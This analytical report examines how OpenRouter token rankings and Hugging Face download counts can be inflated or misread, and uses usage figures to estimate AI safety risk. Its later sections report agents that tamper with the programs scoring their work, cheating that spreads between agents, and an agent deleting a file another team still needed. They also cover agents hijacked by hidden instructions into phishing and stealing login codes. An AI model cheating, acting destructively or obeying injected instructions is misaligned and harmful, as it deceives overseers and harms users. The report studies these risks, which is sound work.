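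Offering a model free and anonymously does not guarantee a high rank. 华尔街见闻's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* (2026) describes Union Alpha, another free anonymous model, which OpenRouter listed on September 16. It processed about 2 billion tokens on its first day and had passed 100 billion when the article appeared, less than a hundredth of Space Bunny's total for its first five days. One early user called it extremely slow. A free model seems to reach trillions of tokens only if it is good and fast enough for agents to run on it all day, so a high count is at least weak evidence of quality.

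There is also a reasonable case for launching a model anonymously, because developers then judge it without knowing whether a famous company made it. The Next Web accepts that a stealth launch is a legitimate way to test a model before announcing it, but objects on data grounds. According to OpenRouter's listing, Ox Alpha's provider kept customers' prompts and the model's responses, though it did not use them for training. Companies with confidential work had good reason to stay away, so the customers who tried the model may differ from those who would later pay for it.

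### The cost of buying a rank

Instead of running a giveaway, a developer could send the requests itself. Agentic traffic on OpenRouter cost an average of $0.12 per million tokens in early November. Tencent's Hy4 preview ranked fifth in the week to October 11 with 8.28 trillion tokens, which would cost about $994,000 at that price.

For a cheap model, the price would be much lower. M3.1 Flash costs $0.15 per million new input tokens, $0.015 per million cached ones and $0.60 per million output tokens. If 85 percent of tokens are cached input, 14 percent new input and 1 percent output, roughly the usual mix for agents, the average is

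0.85 × $0.015 + 0.14 × $0.15 + 0.01 × $0.60 ≈ $0.04 per million tokens.

At that price, 8.28 trillion tokens cost about $330,000. Someone who cared only about the count could lower the bill to about $135,000 by resending the same long text, so that 99 percent of the tokens were cached, and generating almost no output.

A developer that sells its own model through OpenRouter would get most of this money back. It would lose only OpenRouter's 5.5 percent fee on credits and the cost of computing. Nolan reports that DeepSeek's API business had a gross margin of 82.9 percent, so serving customers cost about 17 percent of revenue. With the same margin, a developer that spent $994,000 on its own model would lose about $55,000 in fees and $170,000 in computing, or $225,000 in all. At M3.1 Flash's prices and the usual mix of tokens, the loss would be about $75,000. The loss would be smaller if the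 developer used hardware that would otherwise be idle.

An inference provider could do the same to look busier than its competitors, but this would also raise the token count of a model that other companies sell.

Ranking by spending would not solve the problem. An outsider would have to pay the full amount to raise a rival's share of spending, but a developer buying its own tokens would get most of the money back. OpenRouter's customers spent about $32 million a week in November, so a developer could acquire roughly 5 percent of a week's spending by buying $1.6 million of its own tokens, for a fee of $88,000. It would need very little computing if it set a high price per token.

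None of this is evidence that MiniMax, Z.ai or Tencent bought traffic. Other models recovered after Space Bunny's departure, which is evidence against bought traffic in that case. But the calculation shows that cost alone would not deter a company that values the publicity. At M3.1 Flash's later prices, the 200 trillion tokens that MiniMax gave away would have cost customers about $8 million.

### Defaults, bulk jobs and token targets

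A single popular app can change a model's rank without anyone intending it. Cline, the larger of the two coding tools that led OpenRouter's traffic in April 2025, sent about 18 percent of it, eight times as much as the third-largest app in Fradkin's list. If Cline had sent everything to one model by default, that model would have gained up to 18 percentage points of traffic share. But Cline's users divided their work among several models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second. Fradkin's figures therefore show that traffic was concentrated enough for a new default to cause such a jump, but not that one did.

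DeepSeek's update of October 17 shows how a default can move traffic within one model family. The new version, V4.1 Flash 1017, used the same access point as the old one, so developers' requests could move to it without code changes. 宋 reported that the new version's weekly tokens rose by 801 percent to 33.6 trillion, while those of the older V4.1 Flash fell by 45 percent to 18 trillion. Combined, the two versions grew by about 42 percent. The new version gained about 30 trillion tokens and the older one lost about 15 trillion, so traffic that moved from the older version could account for roughly half of the gain. The following week, DoNews allowed for the same shift by reporting growth of 22 percent for both versions combined.

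Automated bulk jobs can produce a brief spike in token volume that reflects real use but should not be extrapolated. If an archive runs 100 million documents of 5,000 tokens each through a model, the platform records 500 billion input tokens in perhaps a few days and then nothing. A faulty agent adds little by comparison. An agent resending 48,000 tokens every 8.5 seconds would use about 3.4 billion a week, and 2,400 such agents would have to run unnoticed to match fifth place.

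Companies can also encourage waste by rewarding employees for using AI. OpenRouter refers to a fading fashion for using as many tokens as possible, which suggests that some companies did this, but the reference doesn't show how much traffic resulted. An employee expected to use 10 million tokens per working day could reach the target by having an agent repair the same file 17 times, at 590,000 tokens a run. About 166,000 employees would have to do this through OpenRouter, all with the same model, to produce 8.28 trillion tokens in a week. Such targets are therefore more likely to raise total token volume than to decide which model ranks first.

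### Resellers that supply a different model

A ranking can also attribute tokens to the wrong model. If a customer requests a large model and the reseller secretly runs a cheaper one, any record based on the name in the request adds the tokens to the large model's total. The demand is real and the number of tokens may be right, but they are missing from the cheaper model's total.

There is evidence that models sold under the same name do not always behave alike. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared text from 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with text from the original weights, and found a statistically detectable difference in 11. These differences do not prove fraud, since a provider may have compressed the model to cut costs or set it up incorrectly.

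In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and co-authors tested several ways for customers to detect when a provider deliberately replaces or alters the model it advertises. The tactics included compressing the model, replacing it in only some requests, and recognising test questions so that the genuine model could answer them. Methods that used only the text of the answers often failed against these tactics. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each token worked better, but many services don't reveal them. The researchers also considered secure hardware that can certify which model is running, but this would require the provider's cooperation. The study shows that substitution is feasible and hard to detect, but it does not measure how common substitution is or how much it changes rankings.

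Outsiders have had mixed results identifying the developers of anonymous models from their tokenizers. They sent Space Bunny 50 pieces of text and correctly identified MiniMax as the developer because the token counts exactly matched those of MiniMax's models. For Ox Alpha, one tokenizer analysis suggested Microsoft, but Z.ai had built the model. A customer could use the same test to check which model a reseller is serving, but it would often miss a smaller or compressed model from the same family, because related models often share a tokenizer.

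### Safeguards and outside checks

According to the software company Pinggy, OpenRouter limits each account to 20 requests a minute and 50 a day on free models, or 1,000 a day once the account has bought $10 of credits, but sets no limit on tokens. One request to a model like Space Bunny can contain a million tokens. With requests of that length, about 1,200 accounts, with $12,000 of credits among them, could produce 8.28 trillion tokens in a week.

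It is unclear whether these limits applied to Space Bunny. The average text request on OpenRouter contained about 29,000 tokens in early December. At that length, 38.7 trillion tokens would have required about 190,000 accounts, each sending 1,000 requests a day. Either the model had a very large number of heavy users, its requests were much longer than average, or some customers were exempt from the limits.

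OpenRouter also labels anonymous models as third-party previews and excludes free tokens and resellers' traffic from its figures for paid use. These rules help readers recognise promotion, but they would not reveal a developer that paid for its own requests through ordinary accounts. OpenRouter would have to detect that from payment details or patterns of use that outsiders cannot see.

Counting paying customers would be a useful check, since buying a million tokens is easier than recruiting a thousand independent companies. The data that OpenRouter licensed to Borri and colleagues list requests, tokens and dollars for each anonymous account, model and day. Researchers could use them to count a model's customers and see whether a few accounts were responsible for a sudden rise.

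Analysts can measure how concentrated a model's traffic is by calculating its effective number of customers, 1/Σs², where s is each customer's share of the model's tokens. If one account sends half of the tokens and 1,000 others split the rest equally, the effective number is about 4. A low number could result from manipulation or from one very large legitimate app. Analysts can do a rough version of this check with OpenRouter's model pages, which list up to 20 leading apps with their weekly tokens. But apps can keep their names off the list, and a manipulator could divide its traffic among many accounts.

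Retention is harder to fake because a manipulator would have to keep paying. The most informative figures would be the percentage of customers from the free period who still used the model a month after charging began, and how much they used it. OpenRouter published return rates for Terra and Luna within days after their discount ended, so it evidently has the records to calculate them for Space Bunny and Ox Alpha.

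## What download counts measure

OpenRouter can link its token counts to accounts, though outsiders can't. Downloads of open-weight models are harder to link to anyone, because Hugging Face lets people download most models without an account. Its public counter records requests for files, whether they come from people or automated systems.

### How Hugging Face counts a download

A model on Hugging Face is a repository, or folder of files. The weights of a large model may fill dozens of files, so counting each file would make one download look like dozens. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, its servers count only requests for selected files. The default is config.json, a small file that describes the model's structure, but some software libraries have their own rules. The servers count both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only details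 such as its size or version.

A download count can rise without anyone receiving the weights. A program that already has a copy may send a HEAD request each time it starts, to check for a newer version, and each request adds one to the count.

Download counts understate use when a company hosts a model. If the company copies the weights to its own storage once and loads them from there onto 1,000 servers, which answer questions from 2 million people, Hugging Face counts one download. By contrast, a programmer's test script that requests the same model 500 times a day adds 15,000 downloads in a month.

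Hugging Face doesn't correct its public figures for this. Its *Publisher Analytics* states that they are "not deduplicated by user". For datasets, however, *Datasets Download Stats* says that all the files one internet address downloads from a dataset within five minutes count as a single download. Organisations that publish models can pay for logs of individual requests that show the country, the type of request and a scrambled identifier for each user or address. Alibaba could use such logs to estimate how many people download Qwen, but outsiders can't get them.

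The choice of which files to count also affects comparisons between models. GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and a GGUF repository often has a dozen versions of one model, compressed to different sizes. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file because most people download only one, so someone who copies the whole repository adds a dozen downloads. *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, by the Hugging Face employee yjernite, lists further complications, including virtual machines whose addresses keep changing, VPN users, and spam that the company may remove much later.

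Even a model's all-time download total can fall. The forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) records that DeepSeek V4 Pro's total dropped from 6.69 million to 6.00 million between June 8 and June 13, and that Qwen3.5-4B's dropped by 1.7 million. A Hugging Face employee called this a known issue that the team was working on. Estimating daily downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next would have produced negative numbers for both models that week.

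### Automated tests and spam

OPT-125M is a tiny language model that Meta released in 2022. Few people have a reason to use it now, but Longpre and colleagues found that software still downloads it automatically. Their example is vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models on servers. Its developers test proposed changes by running models on the changed code, and they use OPT-125M because it is small enough to load quickly.

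This testing can generate many downloads. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) describes a suite of 266 test jobs and hundreds of test runs a day. If 300 runs a day each included 20 jobs that requested the same model, they would add 180,000 downloads a month. According to Luu, the project now downloads weights once for each cluster of machines, and every job reads the shared copy. This change can lower a model's download count even while the number of tests is rising.

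Some models exist only so that engineers can check that their software runs. One of these, Hugging Face's *tiny-random-OPTForCausalLM*, has random weights, so its output is meaningless. Its page showed 316,506 downloads in one month and no likes. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the leading open-weight models of its time, had 114,000 downloads in its first 30 days.

The largest anomalies are harder to explain. The user llama-anon asked in *🚩 Report* whether the counter was broken when an audio classifier from MIT showed 758 million downloads in a month. By comparison, the whole Qwen family had 153.6 million in February 2026.

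Likes are a rough check on downloads, because a person has to click a button to give one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared the two for 66,909 models that were at least six months old and had at least two likes. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Models with a configuration file were somewhat more common among the most downloaded, but hardly more common among the most liked. Wu and colleagues suggest that these files make a model easier for software to load. The difference may also come partly from how Hugging Face counts downloads, since by default it counts requests for config.json.

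### Removing repeated downloads

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 to remove much of the automated traffic. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million models on the site.

*Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* used the public counter and found 36.45 billion downloads for 50 accounts on October 1, 2025, more than 16 times as many as Longpre and colleagues counted for nearly the whole site. Most downloads on the public counter are therefore probably repeat requests by the same users for the same models.

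The daily limit reduces the test script's 15,000 monthly downloads to 30, but the company with 2 million users still has only one download. The limit may also fail for tests that run on rented machines. Luu describes machines that start up, run a single job and shut down. If each machine has a new internet address and doesn't log in, it may look like a new user.

Longpre and colleagues therefore added a second filter, which counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They argue that better or more efficient models usually appear within a year, after which automatic requests far outnumber real ones. The filter removes the recent downloads of OPT-125M, but also those of older models that people still use. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, had 152.4 million downloads by May 2026, and the filter would exclude every download since July 2025.

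New copies of old models can pass the filter. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, ranked second among models created in the year to August 2025, presumably because someone had uploaded it again. A second copy, labelled as an archive, ranked fifth. Together, the two copies had 3.5 percent of that group's downloads, more than DeepSeek-R1's 2.8 percent, although DeepSeek-R1 ranked first.

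Restricting the ranking to recent models changed the order of countries and developers. Over the whole period, with the one-year filter, American organisations had 27.5 percent of downloads and Chinese ones 6.3 percent. Among models created in the final year, Chinese organisations had 17.1 percent and American ones 15.8 percent. Google was the top developer over the whole period, with 6.5 percent, but wasn't in the top ten for recent models. The top developer for recent models, with 16.4 percent, was lmstudio-community, an online group that repackages other developers' models.

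A spring review by Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6 percent of all downloads. The figure appears to come from Longpre and colleagues, who give it as the share for 2,875 models that each ranked in the top 200 in at least one week. Downloads are still very concentrated, since those models make up about 0.15 percent of all models.

### The ATOM Report

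*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked a much smaller group of about 1,500 language models, leaving out image generators and the small classifiers that dominate Hugging Face's raw totals. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Chinese models had taken the lead in late July 2025.

Their data before July 10, 2025 came from Hugging Face, and they removed unusual spikes from it. For each model with such spikes, they identified outliers using 2.5 times the width of the range that covers the middle half of its daily counts. If the middle half of a model's days had between 8,000 and 12,000 downloads, the usual form of this rule would treat a day with more than 22,000 as an outlier. The rule catches a sudden burst of spam but not a test system that sends the same number of requests every day.

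Lambert and Brand collected the later data themselves and did not filter it. China's lead appeared just as the method changed, and its growth from 23 million downloads in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026 was measured entirely with unfiltered counts. The change applied to every country's models, so it doesn't make the lead false. But it may have raised China's count more than others, because automated tests mostly use small models and most of China's downloads come from a family with many small models.

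The Qwen family had 942 million downloads, or 82 percent of the Chinese total. All other Chinese models together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American total.

Longpre and colleagues' figures suggest that repeated requests account for some of Qwen's lead. When they counted at most one download per user per day, DeepSeek's account had 9.6 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and Qwen's had 4.6 percent. In the ATOM data, Qwen already had 325 million downloads in September 2025, while DeepSeek had 128 million four months later. The comparison isn't exact, because Qwen's ATOM total includes older models. But two major Qwen releases, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, came out in the year to August 2025, so the older models are unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

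China's share depends heavily on which models and downloads researchers include.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Chinese share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All types of model, one download per user per day | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads on the site | Year before March 2026 | 41% | Not given |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, cumulative | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
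| Lambert and Brand | The same models, new downloads only | March 2025 to March 2026 | 62% | 32% |

The first two rows may differ partly because they use different denominators. In Longpre and colleagues' data, 57.6 percent of downloads were of models from individuals or online groups with no country. Without those downloads, China's share would be about 40 percent, almost the same as Hugging Face's 41 percent. Hugging Face cautions researchers that download counts are less reliable for fine-grained rankings and absolute comparisons.

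### The Relative Adoption Metric

A small model normally gets more downloads than a large one because it runs on cheaper hardware and suits automated tests. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters had about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. To compare models of different sizes, they created the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t).

Here D is the number of downloads that model m has t days after its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest count at the same age among leading models in its size class b. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-placed model. Lambert and Brand chose tenth place over the average because one or two hugely popular models can raise the average roughly tenfold.

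Thirty days after release, the Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters had 2.4 million downloads, and the one with 397 billion had 2.2 million. The large model's count was much more unusual for its size. Among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, the tenth-highest count at that age was 500,000, so the small model scored 2.4 million / 500,000 = 4.8. Among models with more than 250 billion, the tenth-highest count was about 218,000, so the large model scored 10.1.

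DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, had 114,000 downloads at the same age, for a score of 114,000 / 218,000 = 0.52. Its score stayed between 0.41 and 0.59 for the model's first 90 days, and Lambert and Brand list it among the models that underperformed.

The metric corrects for model size but not for automated requests, and it works less well in a size class with few strong competitors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 at 180 days, partly because few other models with 100 to 250 billion parameters were popular. By May 2026 it had 37.8 million downloads, while the next most downloaded model in its class had 6.1 million. Newer models also have an advantage over older ones in the comparison group, because cumulative downloads of the tracked models grew sixfold in the year to March 2026.

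A low download count in the first months can also be misleading. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads at 90 days, but 16 million by May 23, 2026, when it was less than 180 days old. That made it the fourth most downloaded model in its class. Either new users or a few automated systems could have caused the increase.

### CAISI's comparison for Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI judged that Kimi K2 Thinking had not spread widely because, by its figures, the model had a tenth of DeepSeek R1's downloads after a month and less than a twentieth of those of gpt-oss. Lambert and Brand's data help show how much of this gap came from model size. Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters and had 385,000 downloads after 30 days. By CAISI's ratios, R1 would have had about 3.9 million at the same age and gpt-oss more than 7.7 million. But the larger of the two gpt-oss versions had only 2.7 million. If the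 two sources counted in roughly the same way, about two-thirds or more of the gpt-oss downloads were of the smaller version, which has 20 billion parameters and can run on a good home computer. Kimi K2 Thinking had about 14 percent as many downloads as the larger version alone.

R1 is a fairer comparison because, at 671 billion parameters, it is in the same size class as Kimi K2 Thinking. R1 was one of the most successful open-weight launches, and on these figures it would have scored about 18 on the Relative Adoption Metric after a month. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 1.77, ahead of the tenth-placed model in its class. CAISI was right that Kimi K2 Thinking's downloads were far below those of the best-known releases, but they were respectable for a model of its size.

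Neither comparison is good evidence of how many people used Kimi K2 Thinking. Hardly anyone can run a trillion-parameter model at home, so most people would have used it through Moonshot's own service or another host, and download counts don't include that use.

### Where downloads and tokens disagree

Lambert and Brand also obtained OpenRouter's monthly figures for the ten most-used open-weight models. They conclude that all the available usage data are "strongly correlated" with Hugging Face downloads and show the same trends and a similar distribution. They don't give a correlation coefficient, but readers can partly test the claim using their figures.

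The claim holds up well for countries. Chinese models had 62 percent of new downloads in the year to March 2026, 70 percent of new derivative models in February and 72.7 percent of the open-weight tokens in January. All three shares had risen sharply, but that is weak evidence of a close link, since almost any two things that grow over the same period are correlated.

Downloads and tokens both put China ahead, but largely because of different companies. Qwen has 82 percent of downloads of Chinese models. In January, DeepSeek had 31.1 percent of open-weight tokens and Xiaomi had 27.2 percent, which left at most 14.4 percent for Qwen and all other Chinese developers combined.

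Qwen and DeepSeek release different kinds of models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all models from OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Qwen accounted for 44 percent of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and DeepSeek for 47 percent of downloads of models with more than 250 billion. People can run the small models themselves, and developers favour them for automated tests. Most customers have to pay a host to run the large ones, so those models appear in OpenRouter's figures.

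Downloads and usage also diverge for DeepSeek V3.2. It was getting about half as many downloads as the tenth-placed model in its class, while DeepSeek's open-weight models handled more tokens on OpenRouter than any other developer's. Some of those tokens may have gone to older DeepSeek models.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model released in December 2025, is the most extreme case. By January it accounted for 27.2 percent of open-weight tokens, without a comparable number of downloads. A few hosts could have handled all that traffic with a few copies of the weights. Space Bunny rose as quickly on OpenRouter while it was free, so a token share after one month isn't proof of lasting demand either.

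Meta's Llama models show the reverse pattern. Their share of open-weight tokens fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, but they had 476 million cumulative downloads in March 2026, second only to Qwen. The token figures count only OpenRouter's ten most-used open-weight models, so Llama models outside the top ten could still have been in use. This limit may also understate Qwen's share, because its use is spread over many models.

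Cumulative downloads are also slow to show a decline in popularity, because they include all past downloads. Monthly downloads are a fairer comparison with monthly tokens, but Qwen leads on that measure too, with 87.5 million in December 2025. Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral and four other developers had 61.3 million combined.

### Copies, derivatives and other sites

A download counts toward the account that uploaded the model, even if another developer trained it. This matters most for quantized models, which store each weight with less precision to save memory. If lmstudio-community quantizes one of Alibaba's Qwen models, downloads of that version count toward lmstudio-community, not Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community and two other groups that repackage models, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22 percent of downloads of recent models.

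Researchers can credit these downloads to the developer of the original model. Longpre and colleagues do so in some of their analyses and consider both methods valid. Crediting the uploader shows whose version people choose, while crediting the original developer shows whose work they depend on. The choice could affect which country leads. Among recent models, China led the United States by only 1.3 percentage points, while 57.6% of downloads were not assigned to any country. Many of those were probably downloads of altered Chinese or American models.

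Quantized copies also weaken the relation between downloads and likes. Wu and colleagues found that 31.1 percent of the less-liked models were quantized, compared with 14.7 percent of the most-liked. When they grouped models by downloads instead, the difference was negligible. They suggest that people download a compressed copy because it is practical, but don't think of it as a separate model that deserves a like.

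The number of derivatives depends just as much on the counting rules. In its spring review, Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 if it includes every model tagged Qwen. Lambert and Brand are stricter, counting a model only if it has more than five downloads and its uploader names one of their tracked models as its base. They also leave out copies merely converted to run on a personal computer. Even so, they attribute an unusual jump in June 2024 mostly to spam.

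A derivative is evidence that somebody worked with a model, unlike a request for config.json. But one person can upload hundreds of derivatives that nobody else uses. Some derivatives also have weakened safeguards, which matters more for assessing misuse than popularity. Companies may never publish their most valuable derivatives on Hugging Face. Thomson Reuters, for example, built its document-review model on Qwen for its own use, and Hugging Face would count it only if the company published it there.

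Hugging Face's counts exclude downloads from other sites. ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba, hosts many of the same models, and *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* notes that Hugging Face is not accessible in China. Chinese developers who download from ModelScope, or from a mirror that copies a model once and passes it on to thousands of people, hardly affect Hugging Face's figures. Lambert and Brand accept that this may lead them to underestimate some models, but think the main trends would hold. The omission strengthens their case for China's lead, because Chinese models are ahead on a site that most people in China can't easily reach. Their lead in worldwide downloads is probably larger than Hugging Face's count suggests.

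## Risks that grow with the amount of use

Usage figures are most useful for safety when the danger comes from faults that can occur in ordinary tasks. An agent may delete a file it should have moved, or a chatbot may give a slanted account of a border dispute. Such faults can cause harm even when the user intends none, and every additional task is another chance for one to occur. A safety agency with time to test only a few models would therefore have good reason to start with the most used ones.

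For a fault of this kind,

expected incidents = N × r

expected harm = N × r × h,

where N is the number of tasks, r is the fault rate (the fraction of tasks in which the fault occurs) and h is the average harm per incident. Suppose agents running on one model carry out 10 million tasks a month and delete the wrong file in one task out of 100,000. Users can expect 100 deletions a month, and 300 lost hours if each deletion costs someone three hours. Doubling the number of tasks doubles both figures. The incidents don't have to be independent of each other, because the long-run average stays the same even if they come in clusters.

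Safety tests provide estimates of r. Requests, tokens and downloads are stand-ins for N.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file and the agent follows them instead of the user's. According to NIST, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

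As evidence of adoption, CAISI cited growth of nearly 1,000 percent in DeepSeek downloads and a request count from OpenRouter. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million requests on the platform within four weeks of its release, about 25 percent more than the roughly 78 million that the American open-weight model used for comparison received in its first month. The request count is closer to the number of tasks in the formula than the download growth is. Even after a nearly elevenfold rise in downloads, the number of tasks could still be small if downloads started from a low base.

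It is tempting to multiply 12 by 1.25 and conclude that DeepSeek caused 15 times as many hijackings. But the first number compares R1-0528 with US frontier models, while the second compares V3.1 with a single open-weight model, and only on OpenRouter. The test results also assume that an attack takes place. In ordinary use,

expected hijackings = N × a × s,

where a is the fraction of tasks in which the agent meets a malicious instruction and s is the fraction of those attacks that succeed. In one of CAISI's tests, Ticong reports, DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for US models. Suppose the 97.5 million requests amounted to 5 million agent tasks, and one task in 10,000 involved an attack. Of the 500 attacks, 185 would succeed at the higher rate and 20 at the lower one. Nobody has published a good estimate of a, and it may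 rise with adoption because attackers have more reason to study a popular model. In that case hijackings would grow faster than use.

The size of the gap between models also depends on the attack. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested resource hijacking, a related attack, on newer models in the same agent software. The attack succeeded 89.6 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 84.1 percent against DeepSeek V4 Pro. The twelvefold difference found in 2025 therefore can't be assumed to hold for later models or other attacks.

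According to MeriTalk, CAISI called its results preliminary and acknowledged that some of its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, objected that CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, were far from the accepted results. Their objection concerns the models' capabilities and does not address the hijacking or adoption figures.

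CAISI's later evaluations have mostly not combined adoption figures with tests for hijacking and censorship. CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 for capability and cost, and published no figures on hijacking, censorship or adoption. Its July evaluation of GLM-5.2 included tests of whether the model would help write software exploits, which is deliberate misuse. The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking comes closest, with download counts and censorship scores but no hijacking test.

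Total use may be the wrong number for estimating how often a model repeats Chinese Communist Party talking points, because the rate depends on the language and subject of the questions. NIST reports that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 percent in English. If 5 percent of the politically sensitive questions were in Chinese and the rest in English, the average would be about 8 percent. If 90 percent were in Chinese, it would be about 24 percent. The scores apply only to politically sensitive questions, which a coding agent may never receive, so a million requests from newspaper readers could matter more for this risk than a billion from programmers.

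### Cheating runs and the number of tasks

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. In the tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8 percent of runs across 25 scenarios. At the other end of the range, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

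If both rates held in real use, the two models would produce the same number of cheating runs when Astra handled

62.8 / 0.8 = 78.5

times as many tasks. One million tasks on Flash would result in 628,000 cheating runs, and so would 78.5 million tasks on Astra.

Suppose Astra handles 200 million tasks. It would cheat in 1.6 million of them, about two and a half times Flash's total. Halving Astra's rate to 0.4 percent would prevent 800,000 cheating runs, more than withdrawing Flash would. Someone who ranked the models only by cheating rate would focus on Flash, and would need usage figures to see that a small improvement in Astra would prevent more cheating.

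The ratio of 78.5 is much less precise than it looks. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of its test five times. If that means about 125 runs per model, Astra's 0.8 percent is a single cheating run, and a second would have reduced the ratio to about 39. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Across that interval, Opus would need between 8 and 52 times as many tasks as Flash to produce the same number of cheating runs.

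Models also rank differently depending on the fault, so each fault needs its own calculation. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to hijacking, but they cheated more often than OpenAI's best models.

Token counts are a poor measure of the number of tasks for this purpose. In the earlier example of an agent repairing a file, the job took 590,000 tokens in 20 steps but 195,000 in ten. If Astra needed 20 steps for a typical task and Flash needed ten, Astra would use about 237 times as many tokens as Flash to do 78.5 times as many tasks. Cheating may also distort the count, since an agent that edits the scoring program can finish sooner than one that does the work. The model that cheats more would then use fewer tokens per task, and its share of tokens would understate its cheating runs.

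Requests have a milder form of the same problem, because one user prompt typically triggers several model calls, as *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) notes for security agents. Conversations are probably the closest available unit to a task, though a long one may still contain several tasks. OpenRouter reports the average number of turns per conversation, so it can already group requests this way.

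### Fault rates outside the laboratory

Even with a perfect task count, the formula needs a fault rate that applies to real tasks. Measured rates of cheating vary widely with how closely researchers look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and checked 1,518 runs individually. With ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of the successful runs involved cheating. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3 percent of all Cybench logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. The audits covered different models and used different denominators, but that can hardly explain the more than tenfold gap between the two figures for successful runs.

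The UK AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST likewise describes CAISI's cheating figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about a model's behaviour.

Customers can also change the rate of faults through their instructions. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest warning against cheating reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent of runs, although four models cheated more after some of the warnings. A company that writes careful instructions may therefore see far fewer faults than another company using the same model, and a token count would not show the difference.

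Vaid's experiments suggest that the fault rate may also depend on how many agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed, 94 percent of agents cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If q is the fraction of agents with a cheating neighbour, the overall rate is

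r = 0.02 + 0.42q.

When q rises from zero to one half, r rises from 2 to 23 percent, even if the number of tasks stays the same. If companies increasingly let agents read each other's work, cheating could grow much faster than usage.

The average harm can also change. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed constant, because more capable models may find methods more damaging and harder to detect. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The same behaviour would do far more harm in a hospital's records system.

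A few severe incidents can cause most of the harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents and rates 38.1 percent of them minor, 17.1 percent significant and 3.4 percent severe. Most of the rest involved no real damage. If a significant incident does 10 times as much harm as a minor one, and a severe incident 100 times as much, the severe incidents account for about 62 percent of the harm. Knowing which models have access to production databases could then be more useful than a precise count of everything they do.

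### Many services on one model

Suppose 1,000 companies each run a service on an AI model, and every model has a 1 percent chance per year of a fault that stops every service using it. The expected number of services that fail each year is ten, whether the companies use different models or the same one. If each company uses a different model and the faults are independent, about ten services fail in a typical year, and more than 25 almost never do. If they all use the same model, there is a 99 percent chance that none fail and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do.

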